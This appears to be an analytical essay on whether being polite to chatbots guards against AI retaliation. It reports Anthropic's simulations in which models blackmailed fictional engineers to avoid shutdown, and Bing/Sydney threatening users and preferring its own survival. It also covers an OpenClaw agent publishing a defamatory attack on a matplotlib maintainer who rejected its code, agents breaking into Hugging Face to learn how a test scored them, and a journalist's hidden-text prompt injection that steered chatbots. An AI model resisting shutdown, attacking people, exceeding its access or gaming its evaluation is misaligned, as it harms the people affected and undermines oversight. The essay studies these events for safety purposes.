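In simulations for Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, models from several developers sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96 percent of trials. Euronews quotes Anthropic as saying that the original source of this behaviour in its models was "internet text that portrays AI as evil".

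*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines whether post-training had accidentally encouraged the misbehaviour or had merely failed to remove a tendency left by pretraining. In a scaled-down version of post-training on a smaller model, the rate of misbehaviour fell slightly and then levelled off. If post-training were the cause, the rate should have risen.

The researchers also found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one of the scenarios when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. They think the model treats the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and continues it with AI behaviour learned in pretraining, most likely from science fiction. When the AI is called Claude, they suggest, the model stays closer to the character it learned in post-training.

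Kutasov and colleagues then trained a base model on 14 million tokens of new stories in which an AI behaves admirably. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, but misbehaviour fell significantly. The blackmail rate dropped from 65 to 19 percent with a larger set of stories and documents about the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. In separate tests, models that behaved better after such training continued to behave better than the others throughout reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards a model for good results.

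This is good evidence that stories about AI can influence a model and that the effect can survive post-training. It is weaker evidence that science fiction caused the blackmail. To show that, Anthropic would have to remove the science fiction from pretraining and check whether the blackmail disappeared, and Kutasov and colleagues describe no such test. Good stories might also outweigh a tendency that came from elsewhere, such as accounts of human blackmailers.

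Tice and colleagues rewrote old novels to include a kind AI, such as a steadfast companion for Huckleberry Finn, but these stories worked much worse than documents about AI making the right choice in a crisis. Their models were small, and the stories mostly took place in harmless settings, which may explain some of the difference.

Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. That doesn't rule out similar behaviour elsewhere. In the original study, the model misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test, so tests may underestimate how often models misbehave outside them. Anthropic (2026) was still studying such failures in the summer of 2026, in simulations with models from six developers.

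### From one model to the next

The inheritance link requires an attitude to pass from one model to a later one. This could happen through text written by or about the earlier model.

Marks and colleagues note that pretraining text includes information about earlier chatbots, which seems to influence the personas of current assistants. If newspapers report that a chatbot threatened its users, the next model learns that chatbots sometimes do this. *Alignment midtraining for animals* reports researcher Evan Hubinger's concern that the problem may get much worse once models think of themselves as superhuman AIs, because the pretraining text about such AIs seems to be far more negative.

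A model can also acquire bad behaviour from text that another model wrote. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-4.1 that had become misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences. The researchers asked it to describe itself, then trained the original GPT-4.1 on the answers. The original became misaligned too, at a slightly higher rate than the model that wrote the answers. Training on self-descriptions from the original GPT-4.1 had no similar effect.

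This comes close to inheriting an attitude. But the first model was already misaligned, and the second was the same model before the harmful training, so the experiment doesn't show that the effect would carry over to a newer, different model.

Developers use their models to write training text. Kutasov and colleagues, for example, had a Claude model draft and rewrite thousands of answers for training. They chose Sonnet 4 over the larger Opus 4 because Opus 4 was more prone to misalignment. A resentful model that hid its attitude could still pass a check for misalignment.

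Developers are also expanding reinforcement learning, which could make a model's character depend less on the text it was trained on. In the comments on Marks and colleagues' post, a reader asks how the persona account differs from *AI 2027*, a near-future scenario in which reinforcement learning distorts the model's existing persona. Marks and colleagues are unsure how well their account will describe future models. If it becomes less accurate, scenes of abuse in old text will matter less, but the models' behavior will also be harder to predict.

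### The missing experiment

The most direct test of learned resentment would be to train a model on text showing abuse of an AI assistant, then measure how it treats people. No such experiment seems to have been published, though a small one could easily have gone unnoticed. The closest work studies abuse without training models on it. For example, *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* measures how models reply within a single conversation.

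Researchers could start with several copies of the same base model and give each an equal amount of one kind of text:

- chats in which users abuse an assistant that stays patient
- chats in which users abuse an assistant that hits back
- stories in which an AI takes revenge on the people who abused it
- quarrels of similar hostility between people
- calm chats about the same tasks

The quarrels between people would show whether any hostile text has the same effect. All the copies would then go through identical post-training.

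Next, the researchers would give each model tasks in which it could harm a user, for instance by sabotaging a job application or leaking private messages. In some tasks the context window would contain old chats in which the user had been rude, in others polite chats, and in the rest no history at all. If h is the share of tasks in which the model harms the user, two results matter:

G = h_no history(abuse) − h_no history(calm)

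R = (h_rude − h_polite)(abuse) − (h_rude − h_polite)(calm)

The label in the last brackets shows which text the model was trained on. G measures general hostility, and a positive value would be evidence of learned resentment. R measures whether training on abuse makes a model single out rude users. Politeness would protect users only if R were positive, because a model with a high G and an R of zero would harm Tom and Ana equally often.

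The researchers would need several training runs for each kind of text, since results could differ between runs by chance. They should test agentic tasks as well as chats, because MacDiarmid and colleagues found a difference between the two. The cost would be manageable, since Tice and colleagues put the cost of training one of their models from scratch at about $35,000, and adding text to an existing base model would cost much less.

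The persona account suggests that training on patient replies to abuse would leave G near zero, while training on revenge stories and on assistants that retaliate would raise it, at least before post-training. The effect on R is harder to guess. Most stories about machine revenge end badly for everybody, but a story in which the AI spares those who were kind would teach the model to distinguish between kind and unkind people, as those who are polite out of precaution expect it to.

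### Whether the fear can feed itself

Many of those stories now come from people joking or worrying about chatbots. Someone who posts that AI will spare the polite and punish the rude adds text that a later model may train on. Tice and colleagues use the term "self-fulfilling misalignment" for cases in which text about misaligned AI makes models less aligned. Precautionary politeness could be an example, because people who write about their fear of retaliation might help bring it about.

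There is a reasonable case that fear of AI retaliation makes politeness to chatbots slightly more sensible, because the fear produces jokes about an uprising that models may then learn from. The Pangolin experiment shows that plain statements about what an AI does can change a model's behaviour, even without examples of that behaviour. Unlike most texts about dangerous AI, jokes about the uprising specify who will suffer, so a model that learned from them could learn to treat rude and polite users differently.

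But the effect is probably small. Tice and colleagues made their extra documents about 1 percent of the training text, which in a corpus of 10 trillion tokens would be 100 billion tokens, or 200 million articles of 500 tokens each. By comparison, the Zhihu debate about thanking AI produced 361 answers. Even at 1 percent, documents about bad AI raised the rate of bad choices by only 6 percentage points before post-training, and the increase disappeared afterwards.

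The argument from scale isn't conclusive, because Tice and colleagues list as an open question whether a fixed quantity of text could be enough to influence a model's behaviour, however large the rest of the corpus is. If so, a few thousand widely copied posts might affect a model's behaviour despite being a small share of the corpus.

The content of the posts also weakens the effect. Many are obvious jokes, and articles on the subject often explain that chatbots don't hold grudges. A model trained on this text learns that people joke about AI revenge, which is different from learning that it will take revenge. It may also treat "AI overlords" as characters separate from itself, much as Claude behaved better under its own name than under other names.

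Developers can remove some of this text. Tice and colleagues did so with a list of terms, and *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* recommends removing duplicates and then screening the first message of each chat for abuse. But such filters miss some cases. A person checked 29 messages that neither of that paper's two detectors had flagged and found that four were abusive.

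Adding good examples to the training text seems to work better than removing bad ones. In the models that Tice and colleagues trained, documents about well-behaved AI reduced bad choices much more than filtering did. Someone who worries about what future models will learn from the internet could write a story about a trustworthy AI, although a single story would have little effect.

### How developers treat their models

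Anthropic has acted on the idea that how people treat and describe AI now will affect later models. Its constitution for Claude, which describes the values and character Claude should have, is partly meant to give a new example of what an AI can be. Marks and colleagues explain that fiction has few examples of some useful traits, such as being comfortable with having no lasting memory or with being turned off. Anthropic therefore trains Claude on text that describes these traits.

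Marks and colleagues also recommend generally treating the Assistant as if it had moral status, whether or not it does. They recommend this partly out of self-interest, because a model that portrays the Assistant as mistreated might also portray it as vengeful. They suggest that developers help models see their situation in a healthy way and avoid using AI for purposes that no plausible character would accept.

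In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models before retiring them and to record any preferences they express about future models, but it did not commit to acting on those preferences. One reason was safety, because some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. Anthropic also cited users' attachment to particular models, the value of old models for research, and the possibility that models have welfare.

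Keeping old weights doesn't preserve anyone's rudeness, since conversations don't change them.

Critics object to treating AI as something that might be wronged. Mustafa Suleyman, writing as head of Microsoft AI in August 2025, argued that research on AI welfare is premature and dangerous because it encourages people to believe that chatbots are conscious. He argued that companies should build AI that doesn't seem conscious. Another possible objection is that public discussion of AI mistreatment also becomes training text, which might teach models to see themselves as victims.

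Marks and colleagues would reply to Suleyman that training a model to deny having feelings could backfire, if the model infers that the Assistant is hiding them. Both sides predict how training affects a model's character. Researchers could test these predictions by training one copy of a model to deny having moral status and another to express uncertainty about it, then checking which copy sabotages its developer more often.

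## Cases in which an AI system turned on a particular person

Someone who says "please" to a chatbot as a precaution imagines a system that could single them out and retaliate. Something like this seems to have happened to a student, a journalist and a volunteer programmer. In each case, a model received text about what the person had done, then produced hostile text about them by name. The model could have received the earlier text through the current conversation, web retrieval, saved memory or training.

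One good case is enough to show that such a channel exists, but not how often it operates, because people publish strange conversations and rarely mention ordinary ones. If ten thousand people asked a chatbot what it thought of them and three got a threat, the public would see only those three answers. A case also can't show that the system felt resentment, because a model trained on human writing can produce the words "I hate you" with or without any feeling behind them.

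### Marvin von Hagen and Bing

In early February 2023 Microsoft gave a small group of users a new version of its search engine Bing, which included a chatbot. One of them was Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student from Germany. Time's *Bing's AI Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter* (2023) recounts how he got the chatbot to reveal its internal codename, Sydney, which it described as confidential, and what appeared to be the rules its makers had given it. Von Hagen posted a screenshot of the exchange on Twitter.

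Five days later, after joking with friends about what AIs probably thought of each of them, he asked Bing about himself. According to Tech Newsday's *Bing chatbot threatens user*, he introduced himself and asked for its honest opinion. Bing listed where he studied, a student project he had co-founded, his internship at Tesla, his birthday and when he had joined Twitter. It then called him talented and curious, but also a threat. The published versions differ slightly, perhaps because he asked more than once. In the one Time quotes, he is "a potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality". Bing added that it didn't want to harm him or be harmed by him, and ended with a smiley face. When von Hagen asked whether its survival mattered more than his, it replied that it would probably choose its own.

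The chatbot's answer almost certainly drew on web search results. Pretraining takes months, so a five-day-old post could not have been in the model's weights. Von Hagen had done little more in the new chat than give his name, so he hadn't provoked the answer there. The personal details were all public, and the chatbot probably found his posts about Sydney along with them.

The hostile tone doesn't need much explanation either. The chatbot's context window probably held rules that made certain information confidential, a report that a named man had published it, and his question about what the chatbot honestly thought of him. An answer that treats him as a threat is a fairly natural way to continue that text.

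Rudeness seems to have played no part. Bing complained that von Hagen had manipulated it and exposed its secrets, and neither account mentions an insult. His screenshot would still have been on Twitter if he had been polite. A chatbot's web search could also find a public post in which a user boasted under their own name about being rude, but it can't find Tom's insult, which is in a private chat.

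Microsoft said Bing could behave oddly in long sessions, of fifteen or more questions. That explanation doesn't fit von Hagen's case well, but it may fit others. Bing told Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, that it could blackmail, hack and ruin him, and then deleted its messages. Time doesn't report what Lazar had written beforehand, so we can't tell from his case whether rudeness sets off threats.

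Von Hagen told Time that he didn't feel at risk of revenge, because Bing could do so little. He was scared about the long term, but he thought that an AI able to harm him would be a problem for humanity as well. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, said in the same article that he expected systems of this type to become a danger to human existence, though he doubted that words like "malevolent" make sense for them.

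### Kevin Roose and the later models

On 14 February 2023, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, talked to the same chatbot for two hours. He asked about its "shadow self", a term from Jungian psychology for the hidden side of a personality. The chatbot described dark desires, declared its love for him and told him to leave his wife. In *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife*, Roose recalls that his column about the conversation led to nonstop news coverage, mentions in congressional hearings and a craft beer called Sydney Loves Kevin. Microsoft then added restrictions that ended the outbursts.

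Sydney had professed love for Kevin Roose, but other models were later hostile to him. In his August 2024 New York Times article *How Do You Change a Chatbot's Mind?*, Roose wrote that readers had for months been sending him screenshots in which chatbots seemed oddly hostile when his name came up. The most striking example, in a passage that Longreads reproduces, came from a version of Llama 3, a Meta model released more than a year after Sydney. When a user asked it, "How do you feel about Kevin Roose these days?", it answered with a bitter rant several paragraphs long that ended, "I hate Kevin Roose."

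Roose's explanation is that articles about him and Sydney entered the training data of later models, which learned to associate his name with the end of a well-known chatbot and so, as he puts it, saw him as a threat. He says AI researchers he spoke to, including some who had worked on Bing, supported this theory. Another researcher, Andrej Karpathy, compared his situation to a real-life Roko's basilisk.

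If Roose is right, a model from a different company turned against him over what he did to an earlier chatbot, without having access to the original conversation. That would make his case the closest of any to the inheritance link.

The research on memorization partly supports his theory. It suggests that models are most likely to retain text that is distinctive and repeated on many websites, as the story of Roose and Sydney was. But a model could remember that Roose wrote about Sydney without being hostile to him, so memorization alone doesn't explain the hostility.

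The web developer Bjarnason argues, more simply, that a chatbot produces the most plausible response, so the rant only shows how people on the internet tend to react to Roose's name. On his account, the hostility still comes from training text, but the model is copying people's opinion of a journalist and has no stake in what happened to Sydney. He gives no evidence that most people on the internet dislike Roose.

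If Bjarnason's explanation is right, a model should be about as hostile to any other journalist whom people insult online as often as they insult Roose, even one who has never written about AI. It should also be hostile when playing a human character. If Roose's explanation is right, the hostility should be strongest when the model speaks as an AI.

The wording of the question probably mattered as well. "How do you feel about Kevin Roose these days?" implies that the model has feelings about him, that they have a history and that something may have changed. A model with information about the Sydney story could easily make up a quarrel that fits. Asking what Roose has written would be a better test of whether the model was hostile to him. The readers' screenshots have a similar weakness, because readers had little reason to send him a chatbot's polite summary of his career.

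Another possibility is that the chatbots had articles about Sydney in their context windows when they answered, since some chatbots search the web when a user asks about a living person. Roose's attempt to repair his reputation shows how much retrieved text can change a chatbot's answers.

According to The Decoder's *New York Times writer exposes how AI models can be fooled*, experts advised the writer to place favourable information on websites that AI systems often use as sources. He also added invisible white text and coded instructions to his own website, telling AI models to portray him favourably. Within days, chatbots were praising him and leaving out the negative coverage unless someone asked for it. As a test, he had included in the hidden text a false claim that he had won the Nobel Peace Prize for building orphanages on the moon. ChatGPT repeated the claim but described it as humorous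 and untrue.

The detail about the orphanages is the most useful evidence in the episode. ChatGPT probably didn't invent it, and the answers changed too quickly for new training to explain the change, so ChatGPT must have got the detail by retrieval. It is less clear why the chatbots became friendlier, and Roose couldn't rule out a coincidence. On his website, he now sums up the attempt as "It worked, sort of."

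But a successful repair by retrieval doesn't show that the original hostility came the same way. Kind words in the context window might simply outweigh a bias in the weights. To test Roose's theory, researchers would have to turn web search off, ask neutral questions and compare models trained before and after the Sydney story broke:

E = (h_Roose − h_other) after − (h_Roose − h_other) before

Here h is the share of hostile answers, and "other" is a technology journalist of similar fame. A clearly positive E would mean that something published since February 2023 had made models more hostile to Roose in particular. It wouldn't show whether the models were siding with Sydney or copying Roose's critics. Nobody seems to have run this test.

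Training text probably contributed to the Llama rant, since a model without web search could only know about Roose from training. Much of the hatred probably came from the question, though exactly how much is unknown.

As with von Hagen, nothing suggests that AI systems turned on Roose because he was rude. He asked strange questions and published an article that embarrassed Microsoft. Other people may well have sworn at Bing that month, but unless someone wrote about them by name, later models had little text from which to learn about them.

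The Decoder also mentions Martin Bernklau, a court reporter whom Microsoft's Copilot falsely accused of crimes he had been covering for years. Bernklau had not offended any chatbot. His name appeared alongside descriptions of crimes in his own articles, and Copilot presumably confused him with the defendants. A false accusation like this could do someone far more harm than Llama's rant.

### Scott Shambaugh and the agent that hit back

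The system in the third case could take actions as well as talk. Scott Shambaugh volunteers as a maintainer of matplotlib, a free software library for drawing charts, with about 130 million downloads a month. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he explains that AI tools had flooded the project with poor code, so the maintainers required every contribution to involve a human who understood the change.

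Early in 2026 people began using OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act on its own on a computer and across the internet. In February an OpenClaw agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to matplotlib that replaced one function with a faster one. By the agent's measurements, this cut the time for an operation by 36 percent, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds.

Shambaugh closed the request because the task was meant for human newcomers. He had found the improvement himself, and writing it up for beginners took him longer than making the change would have.

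The agent then published an attack on him and logged the episode in *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), where it listed "Fight back" among the lessons it drew. According to the log, it looked up Shambaugh's past contributions, found that the project had accepted a 25 percent speed improvement from him, and took this as proof of hypocrisy. Under the heading "Counterattack", it recorded that it had written a "scathing blog post", put it online and linked to it in a comment on the closed request.

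The post attributed Shambaugh's decision to ego and insecurity. Shambaugh said it also presented invented details as fact and used personal information the agent had found online.

Rathbun (2026) then apologized in *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned*, but the original attack stayed online. In the apology, Rathbun admits to having crossed a line and accepts that maintainers have good reasons for setting limits.

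Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, usually where people had linked directly to its blog. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations from him that a second AI tool had made up, though not in retaliation. It later retracted the article.

#### Whether the agent acted alone

Six days after the attack, the person running the agent came forward anonymously. In an account that Shambaugh reproduces, the operator described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could find and fix bugs in scientific software. The operator switched the agent between models from several companies, told it to blog about its work and otherwise gave it short replies such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it went online. When the agent reported that people were criticizing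 it, the operator told it to act more professionally.

The operator also shared SOUL.md, the file that defined the agent's personality. It describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructs it to have strong opinions, not to let "humans or AI bully or intimidate you", and not to be an asshole. The file contains no instruction to attack anyone, and Shambaugh points out that it has none of the elaborate tricks people normally use to get around a model's safety training.

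Shambaugh considered three explanations and gave his odds for each.

| Explanation | Some of the evidence for it | His odds |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without instructions or approval | It did the research too fast for a person, and the attack stayed up after the apology | 75% |
| The operator ordered or approved the attack | The operator is anonymous, could send the agent messages at any time and waited six days to come forward | 20% |
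| A person wrote it and pretended to be an AI | No agent was known to have done this before, and people often pose as bots on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents | 5% |

The best evidence on timing is the record of the agent's activity on GitHub, where matplotlib's developers work. According to Shambaugh's reconstruction, the agent was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours into that period. A person pretending to be an AI would have needed sleep, so this counts strongly against the third explanation.

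The pattern of activity does much less to separate the first two explanations, because an agent given a one-line order to hit back would have left the same pattern. Shambaugh's odds of almost four to one against an order therefore rest largely on weaker evidence, including the operator's word. The agent also apologized and made no other attacks, which would be unlikely for a troll. The agent's own account isn't much help. It wrote in a later comment that its operator hadn't told it to stop arguing until after the incident, but in the same comment it claimed to have deployed itself.

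Others were less sure. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) thought that an OpenClaw agent might well do this by itself, but that it is also trivial to prompt one to do it. A reader of Shambaugh's blog suspected that a person was role-playing through the agent, because the attack differed so much in tone from its other posts. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) lists both the operator and the underlying model as unidentified. Shambaugh's 75 percent is a reasonable estimate, but outsiders cannot check the most important part of it.

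#### Whether it was a grudge

If the agent did act alone, this is the clearest known case of retaliation by an AI system. The refusal was in the agent's context window, web searches supplied the material for the attack, and the personality file worked as a form of saved memory. The style probably came from training text, since programmers commonly wrote angry posts about gatekeeping long before AI agents did.

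Shambaugh had refused the agent's contribution for a reason that applied to every AI agent, and he hadn't been rude about it. A gentler refusal might have helped slightly, because the agent's file included an instruction to stand up to bullies. But to be safe from an agent like this one, he would have had to accept its code, which is a much larger concession than being polite.

The attack may also have been a tactic. An agent that wants its code accepted has a reason to pressure the person who rejected it, whether or not it resents him. The agent told Shambaugh in a comment to judge the code, not the coder, and he saw the episode as an attempt to bully its way into the software. The attempt would have failed anyway, because the maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile to be worthwhile.

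The agent's hostility also seemed too brief for a grudge. The agent apologized within the same 59 hours, and Shambaugh knows of no further attacks. A model whose hostility depends on the text it is given could change this quickly when it receives new text, such as complaints from other programmers and a message from its operator.

But an agent like this could keep a grudge by writing it down. The personality file says that the agent starts each session fresh and that "These files _are_ your memory", and it invites the agent to rewrite them. The operator didn't know when the line about not standing down had appeared, so the agent may have added it. It could have added a list of enemies in the same way. Because the operator switched between models, a different model could then have acted on the list.

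An agent's notes would satisfy all three links without any training. The file would hold the record, a model would form the attitude by reading it, and the next model would inherit both when the operator loaded the file. Deleting the notes would end the grudge. There is no sign that the agent did this to Shambaugh, although it wrote in its log that it planned to document future incidents and watch whether he responded. Someone who fears an AI with a long memory has more reason to worry about an agent's notes than about its weights, at least for now.

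### Harm without a grudge

Shambaugh's case seems to be better documented than any later one in which an AI system pursued a named person over how that person had treated it. The most serious incident of the following months came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. That incident did not involve agents pursuing a person over their treatment.

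METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack and found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scoring them.

Nothing in this finding suggests that anyone at Hugging Face had offended the agents, or that the agents were targeting people who had been rude to them. Being polite to chatbots wouldn't have protected the company's staff. METR's conclusion about motive is tentative, and an agent's written reasons may not be the full explanation. But curiosity about a score would be enough to explain the break-in without assuming a grudge.

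Shambaugh was an obstacle to an agent trying to get its code accepted, while Hugging Face became a target for agents trying to learn about their test. Although the motives differed, in both cases the harm is easier to explain by what the agents were trying to do than by anyone's tone.

These incidents are too few to show that rudeness never makes an AI system turn on someone. ChatGPT returned insults in the disputes that Tantucci and Culpeper gave it, so an agent with internet access might go further after a long quarrel. So far, though, the named individuals who have drawn hostility from an AI had leaked its rules, written about it in a newspaper or rejected its code.

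## The argument that politeness is cheap insurance

Someone can accept that no known AI system has retaliated against a person for being rude and still say "please". The chance of retaliation may be tiny, but it isn't zero, and saying the word takes little effort. People insure their houses against fire without expecting one. On this view, even a small chance of a terrible loss justifies a trivial effort to avoid it, so the fear doesn't have to be well founded.

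### When courtesy pays

Courtesy pays if

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that an AI able to punish people arises, d is the amount by which courtesy would then reduce a person's own chance of punishment, L is the loss that punishment would bring, and c is the cost of being courteous.

Suppose Tom puts p at 1 in 100 and counts punishment as a loss of $10 million. He expects to send chatbots another 10,000 requests in his life. Typing "please" takes him a second each time, and he values his time at $20 an hour, so c is about $56. With these invented numbers, p × L is $100,000, and courtesy is worth its cost if d is more than about 1 in 1,800.

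Whether d is that large depends on the three links. Suppose Tom gives a 1 in 10 chance that a record of his manners reaches the AI, a 1 in 10 chance that the record would turn it against him if he had been impolite, and a 1 in 10 chance that it would then act. Then d is 1 in 1,000 and the expected benefit is $100, so the insurance is worth buying. If he lowers just one of the three chances to 1 in 100, the benefit falls to $10 and the insurance is no longer worth buying. The conclusion therefore depends on the evidence about the links, which the argument had seemed to make unnecessary.

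One "please" in 10,000 requests would hardly change how an AI saw Tom, so it would provide only a tiny part of d. Its cost, about half a cent, therefore shouldn't be compared with the whole $10 million.

Many people would say that their c is zero or less, because they are polite by habit and would find it harder to leave out "please" than to say it. For them, any positive d is enough. But they would say "please" anyway, so the insurance doesn't change what they do.

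The argument works better as a reason not to insult a chatbot. Tom would have saved time by leaving out "you useless machine". Unless he enjoys venting, he gives up nothing by stopping, so even a very small positive d would count in favour of it.

### The energy behind a "thank you"

Tom's $56 leaves out electricity, which matters less than his time. Delavande and colleagues measured 0.245 watt-hours per "thank you". At that rate, someone who thanked a chatbot ten times a day would use about 0.9 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs nine cents at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Typing those messages, at a second each, would take about $20 worth of Tom's time.

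Most of the energy goes into the model's reply. Delavande and colleagues fitted separate formulas to the energy that the graphics processor used for reading the conversation and for writing the answer. Added together, and without two constants that nearly cancel out, they give

E ≈ 0.0000605 s + 0.00213 g + 0.000000287 s g

where E is in watt-hours, s is the number of tokens in the conversation so far and g is the number of tokens in the reply. Leaving aside the small last term, a token that the model writes takes about 35 times as much energy as one that it reads.

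A separate "thank you" message uses more energy than a "please" within a request, because the model answers it. Adding "please" to a request that Tom was going to send anyway gives the model about one more token to read. With a reply of 100 tokens, that extra token takes less than 0.0001 watt-hours, which is less than 1/2,000 of the energy used by the average "thank you" message. Someone who wants to save energy could put the thanks at the start of the next request.

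These figures come from a model with 8 billion parameters that handled one request at a time. Commercial services usually process many requests together, which reduces the energy used per request, but they also run larger models, which use more. The measurements therefore don't show whether Altman's "tens of millions" was right.

Emhail's *Do we need to be saying 'please' and 'thanks' to AI?* quotes Cliff Jurkiewicz, a vice president at the AI company Phenom, who estimates that if everyone in the United States were extra polite to AI for a year, the extra politeness could use about a gigawatt, which he compares to a nuclear reactor. A gigawatt is a rate of energy use, so he presumably means a reactor running all year. To use that much energy at 0.245 watt-hours per thank-you, every American would have to thank a chatbot nearly 290 times a day.

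Andrew Lensen, who directs the AI programme at Victoria University of Wellington, told Emhail that such claims may be overblown because most of the energy goes into generating complex answers, and the measurements support his view.

### Pascal's wager

Arnet compares precautionary politeness to the French mathematician Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century argument for believing in God. In *Pensées*, Pascal argued that reason can't settle whether God exists, but that everyone has to bet one way or the other. He recommended betting on God: "If you gain, you gain all; if you lose, you lose nothing."

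Pascal then imagines a reader who worries about staking too much. He answers that the prize is an eternity of happiness, while the stake is finite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* expresses this as

E(wager for God) = ∞ × p + f × (1 − p) = ∞

where p is the probability that God exists and f is the finite value of having wagered for God if he doesn't. The result is infinite for any p above zero, so it makes no difference how unlikely God is.

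Precautionary politeness doesn't have this advantage. Arnet points out that the harm an AI could do is severe but finite, so more likely concerns can outweigh it. He doubts that there is a compelling argument from expected consequences, because the probabilities are tiny and "please" would probably have little effect. Tom's example supports that doubt unless Tom can justify a fairly high value for d.

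A defender could try to restore the infinity by imagining an AI that tortures people forever, but infinite values make it impossible to choose between actions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God*, people who brush their teeth and people who don't both have some chance of infinite bliss, so both actions have the same expected value. Likewise, polite and rude people would both have some chance of endless torture, so both would have an infinite expected loss. Jordan (1998), in *Pascal's wager revisited*, advises defenders of the wager to give up infinite utility because it is incompatible with the standard axioms of decision theory. With a finite loss, the argument again depends on how likely retaliation is.

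### AIs that punish flattery

The best-known objection to Pascal's wager is that there are many possible gods. Denis Diderot, the French philosopher, remarked that an imam could reason in the same way. If one god rewards Catholics and another rewards Muslims, the wager gives no reason to worship one rather than the other. Some possible gods would punish people for taking Pascal's advice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the "Professor's God", who rewards people for humbly remaining sceptical when they lack evidence and punishes those who believe out of self-interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mentions a similar "perverse master", who might punish people who wager for him.

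A future AI might likewise dislike flattery or insincerity. Then d is the difference between two risks,

d = r − k

where r is the chance that the AI would punish Tom for leaving out courtesy, and k is the chance that it would punish him for courtesy he used to protect himself. With his other numbers unchanged, the results are as follows.

| r | k | d | Expected benefit | After the $56 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
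| 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 0.001 | $100 | $44 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0 | $0 | −$56 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | −0.001 | −$100 | −$156 |

Imagining a worse punishment doesn't help the argument. If L were ten times as large, the expected benefit would rise to $1,000 in the top row but fall to −$1,000 in the bottom row. Higher stakes give Tom a reason to be polite only if he knows which risk is greater.

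An AI that punished people for saying "please" seems less likely than one that punished people for abuse, because today's models learn from human writing, in which people take offence at insults far more often than at ordinary manners. This gives defenders of politeness a better reason to discount the first possibility than some defenders of Pascal's wager have for dismissing bizarre gods. It is hard to say why that dismissal is more than prejudice.

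But human writers also criticize people who are polite for personal gain. In the *Inferno*, Dante puts flatterers deeper in hell than murderers. An AI couldn't tell from the word "please" in a chat why someone typed it, but people who are polite as a precaution often joke about their motive online, under their own names. An AI that could read their old chats could probably read those posts too.

Pascal advises people who can't believe to act as if they did, by taking holy water and having masses said, and expects belief to follow. Courtesy that starts as a precaution could likewise become sincere with practice, and an AI that hated insincerity would then have less to punish.

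For insults, r is probably greater than k. For leaving out "please", both are probably close to zero, and no good evidence shows which is larger.

### Roko's basilisk

An AI might also have a reason to punish people for what they did before it existed. In July 2010 a user called Roko posted an argument of this kind on LessWrong, a community blog about rationality and AI. In the central passage, quoted in LessWrong's *Roko's Basilisk*, Roko suggested that a benevolent superintelligent AI might have committed itself in advance to punishing people who knew about threats to humanity's survival but didn't give all their disposable income to reducing them. The expectation of punishment would make people donate more, which would make a good outcome more likely.

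The difficulty is that the AI doesn't exist yet when people make their choice. An explanation on LessWrong uses two agents, Alice, who lives now, and Bob, who will exist later. In the example, Alice knows exactly how Bob makes decisions, and she knows that Bob will do things she dislikes unless she leaves Bob a large sum of money. Because she knows this, the threat is effective before Bob exists.

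Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, replied that a future agent would have no incentive to carry out the threat, because "it just expends resources at no gain to itself." By the time Bob exists, Alice has either left the money or not, and hurting her can't change that. This is the answer under causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by its effects. Since Alice can work out that Bob won't hurt her, she has no reason to pay.

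Diderot asked a similar question about hell in *Thoughts on Religion*, written in 1770. He wondered why anyone would punish a guilty man if no good could come of it.

Yudkowsky didn't think causal decision theory settled the matter. He had proposed an alternative, timeless decision theory, in which an agent also considers that others may base their decisions on predictions of what it will decide. If Alice can predict Bob accurately, Bob might do better by being the kind of agent that carries out its threats. But Yudkowsky saw other obstacles, and wrote that nobody on Earth knows enough about a future AI to put themselves in Alice's position, even on purpose. An AI would also prefer that people believe the threat without it having to use resources to carry it out. And people who firmly refuse to give in to blackmail remove the motive for threatening them.

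LessWrong users generally rejected Roko's argument, but not all of them consider the replies conclusive. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a later post on the site, argues that an AI could limit the resources its threat requires by carrying it out in only a small share of the possible worlds where the AI exists. The post also discusses an objection, similar to the many-gods objection, that many possible AIs would compete for people's obedience and each would have a reason to punish those who obeyed another. It replies that AIs clever enough to make such threats could probably also agree among themselves, but it does not prove that they would.

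Even if Roko's argument worked, it wouldn't support precautionary politeness. His AI punishes people for not helping to bring about a good future, and saying "please" to a chatbot doesn't help. Paying for a subscription, as Tom does, would do more to placate it. An AI that punished rudeness would have even less to gain, because rudeness to an earlier chatbot wouldn't have delayed its creation. The threat also depends on people knowing in detail what the AI will do, and Altman admits that they don't when he says "you never know".

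### Revenge, deterrence and judging character

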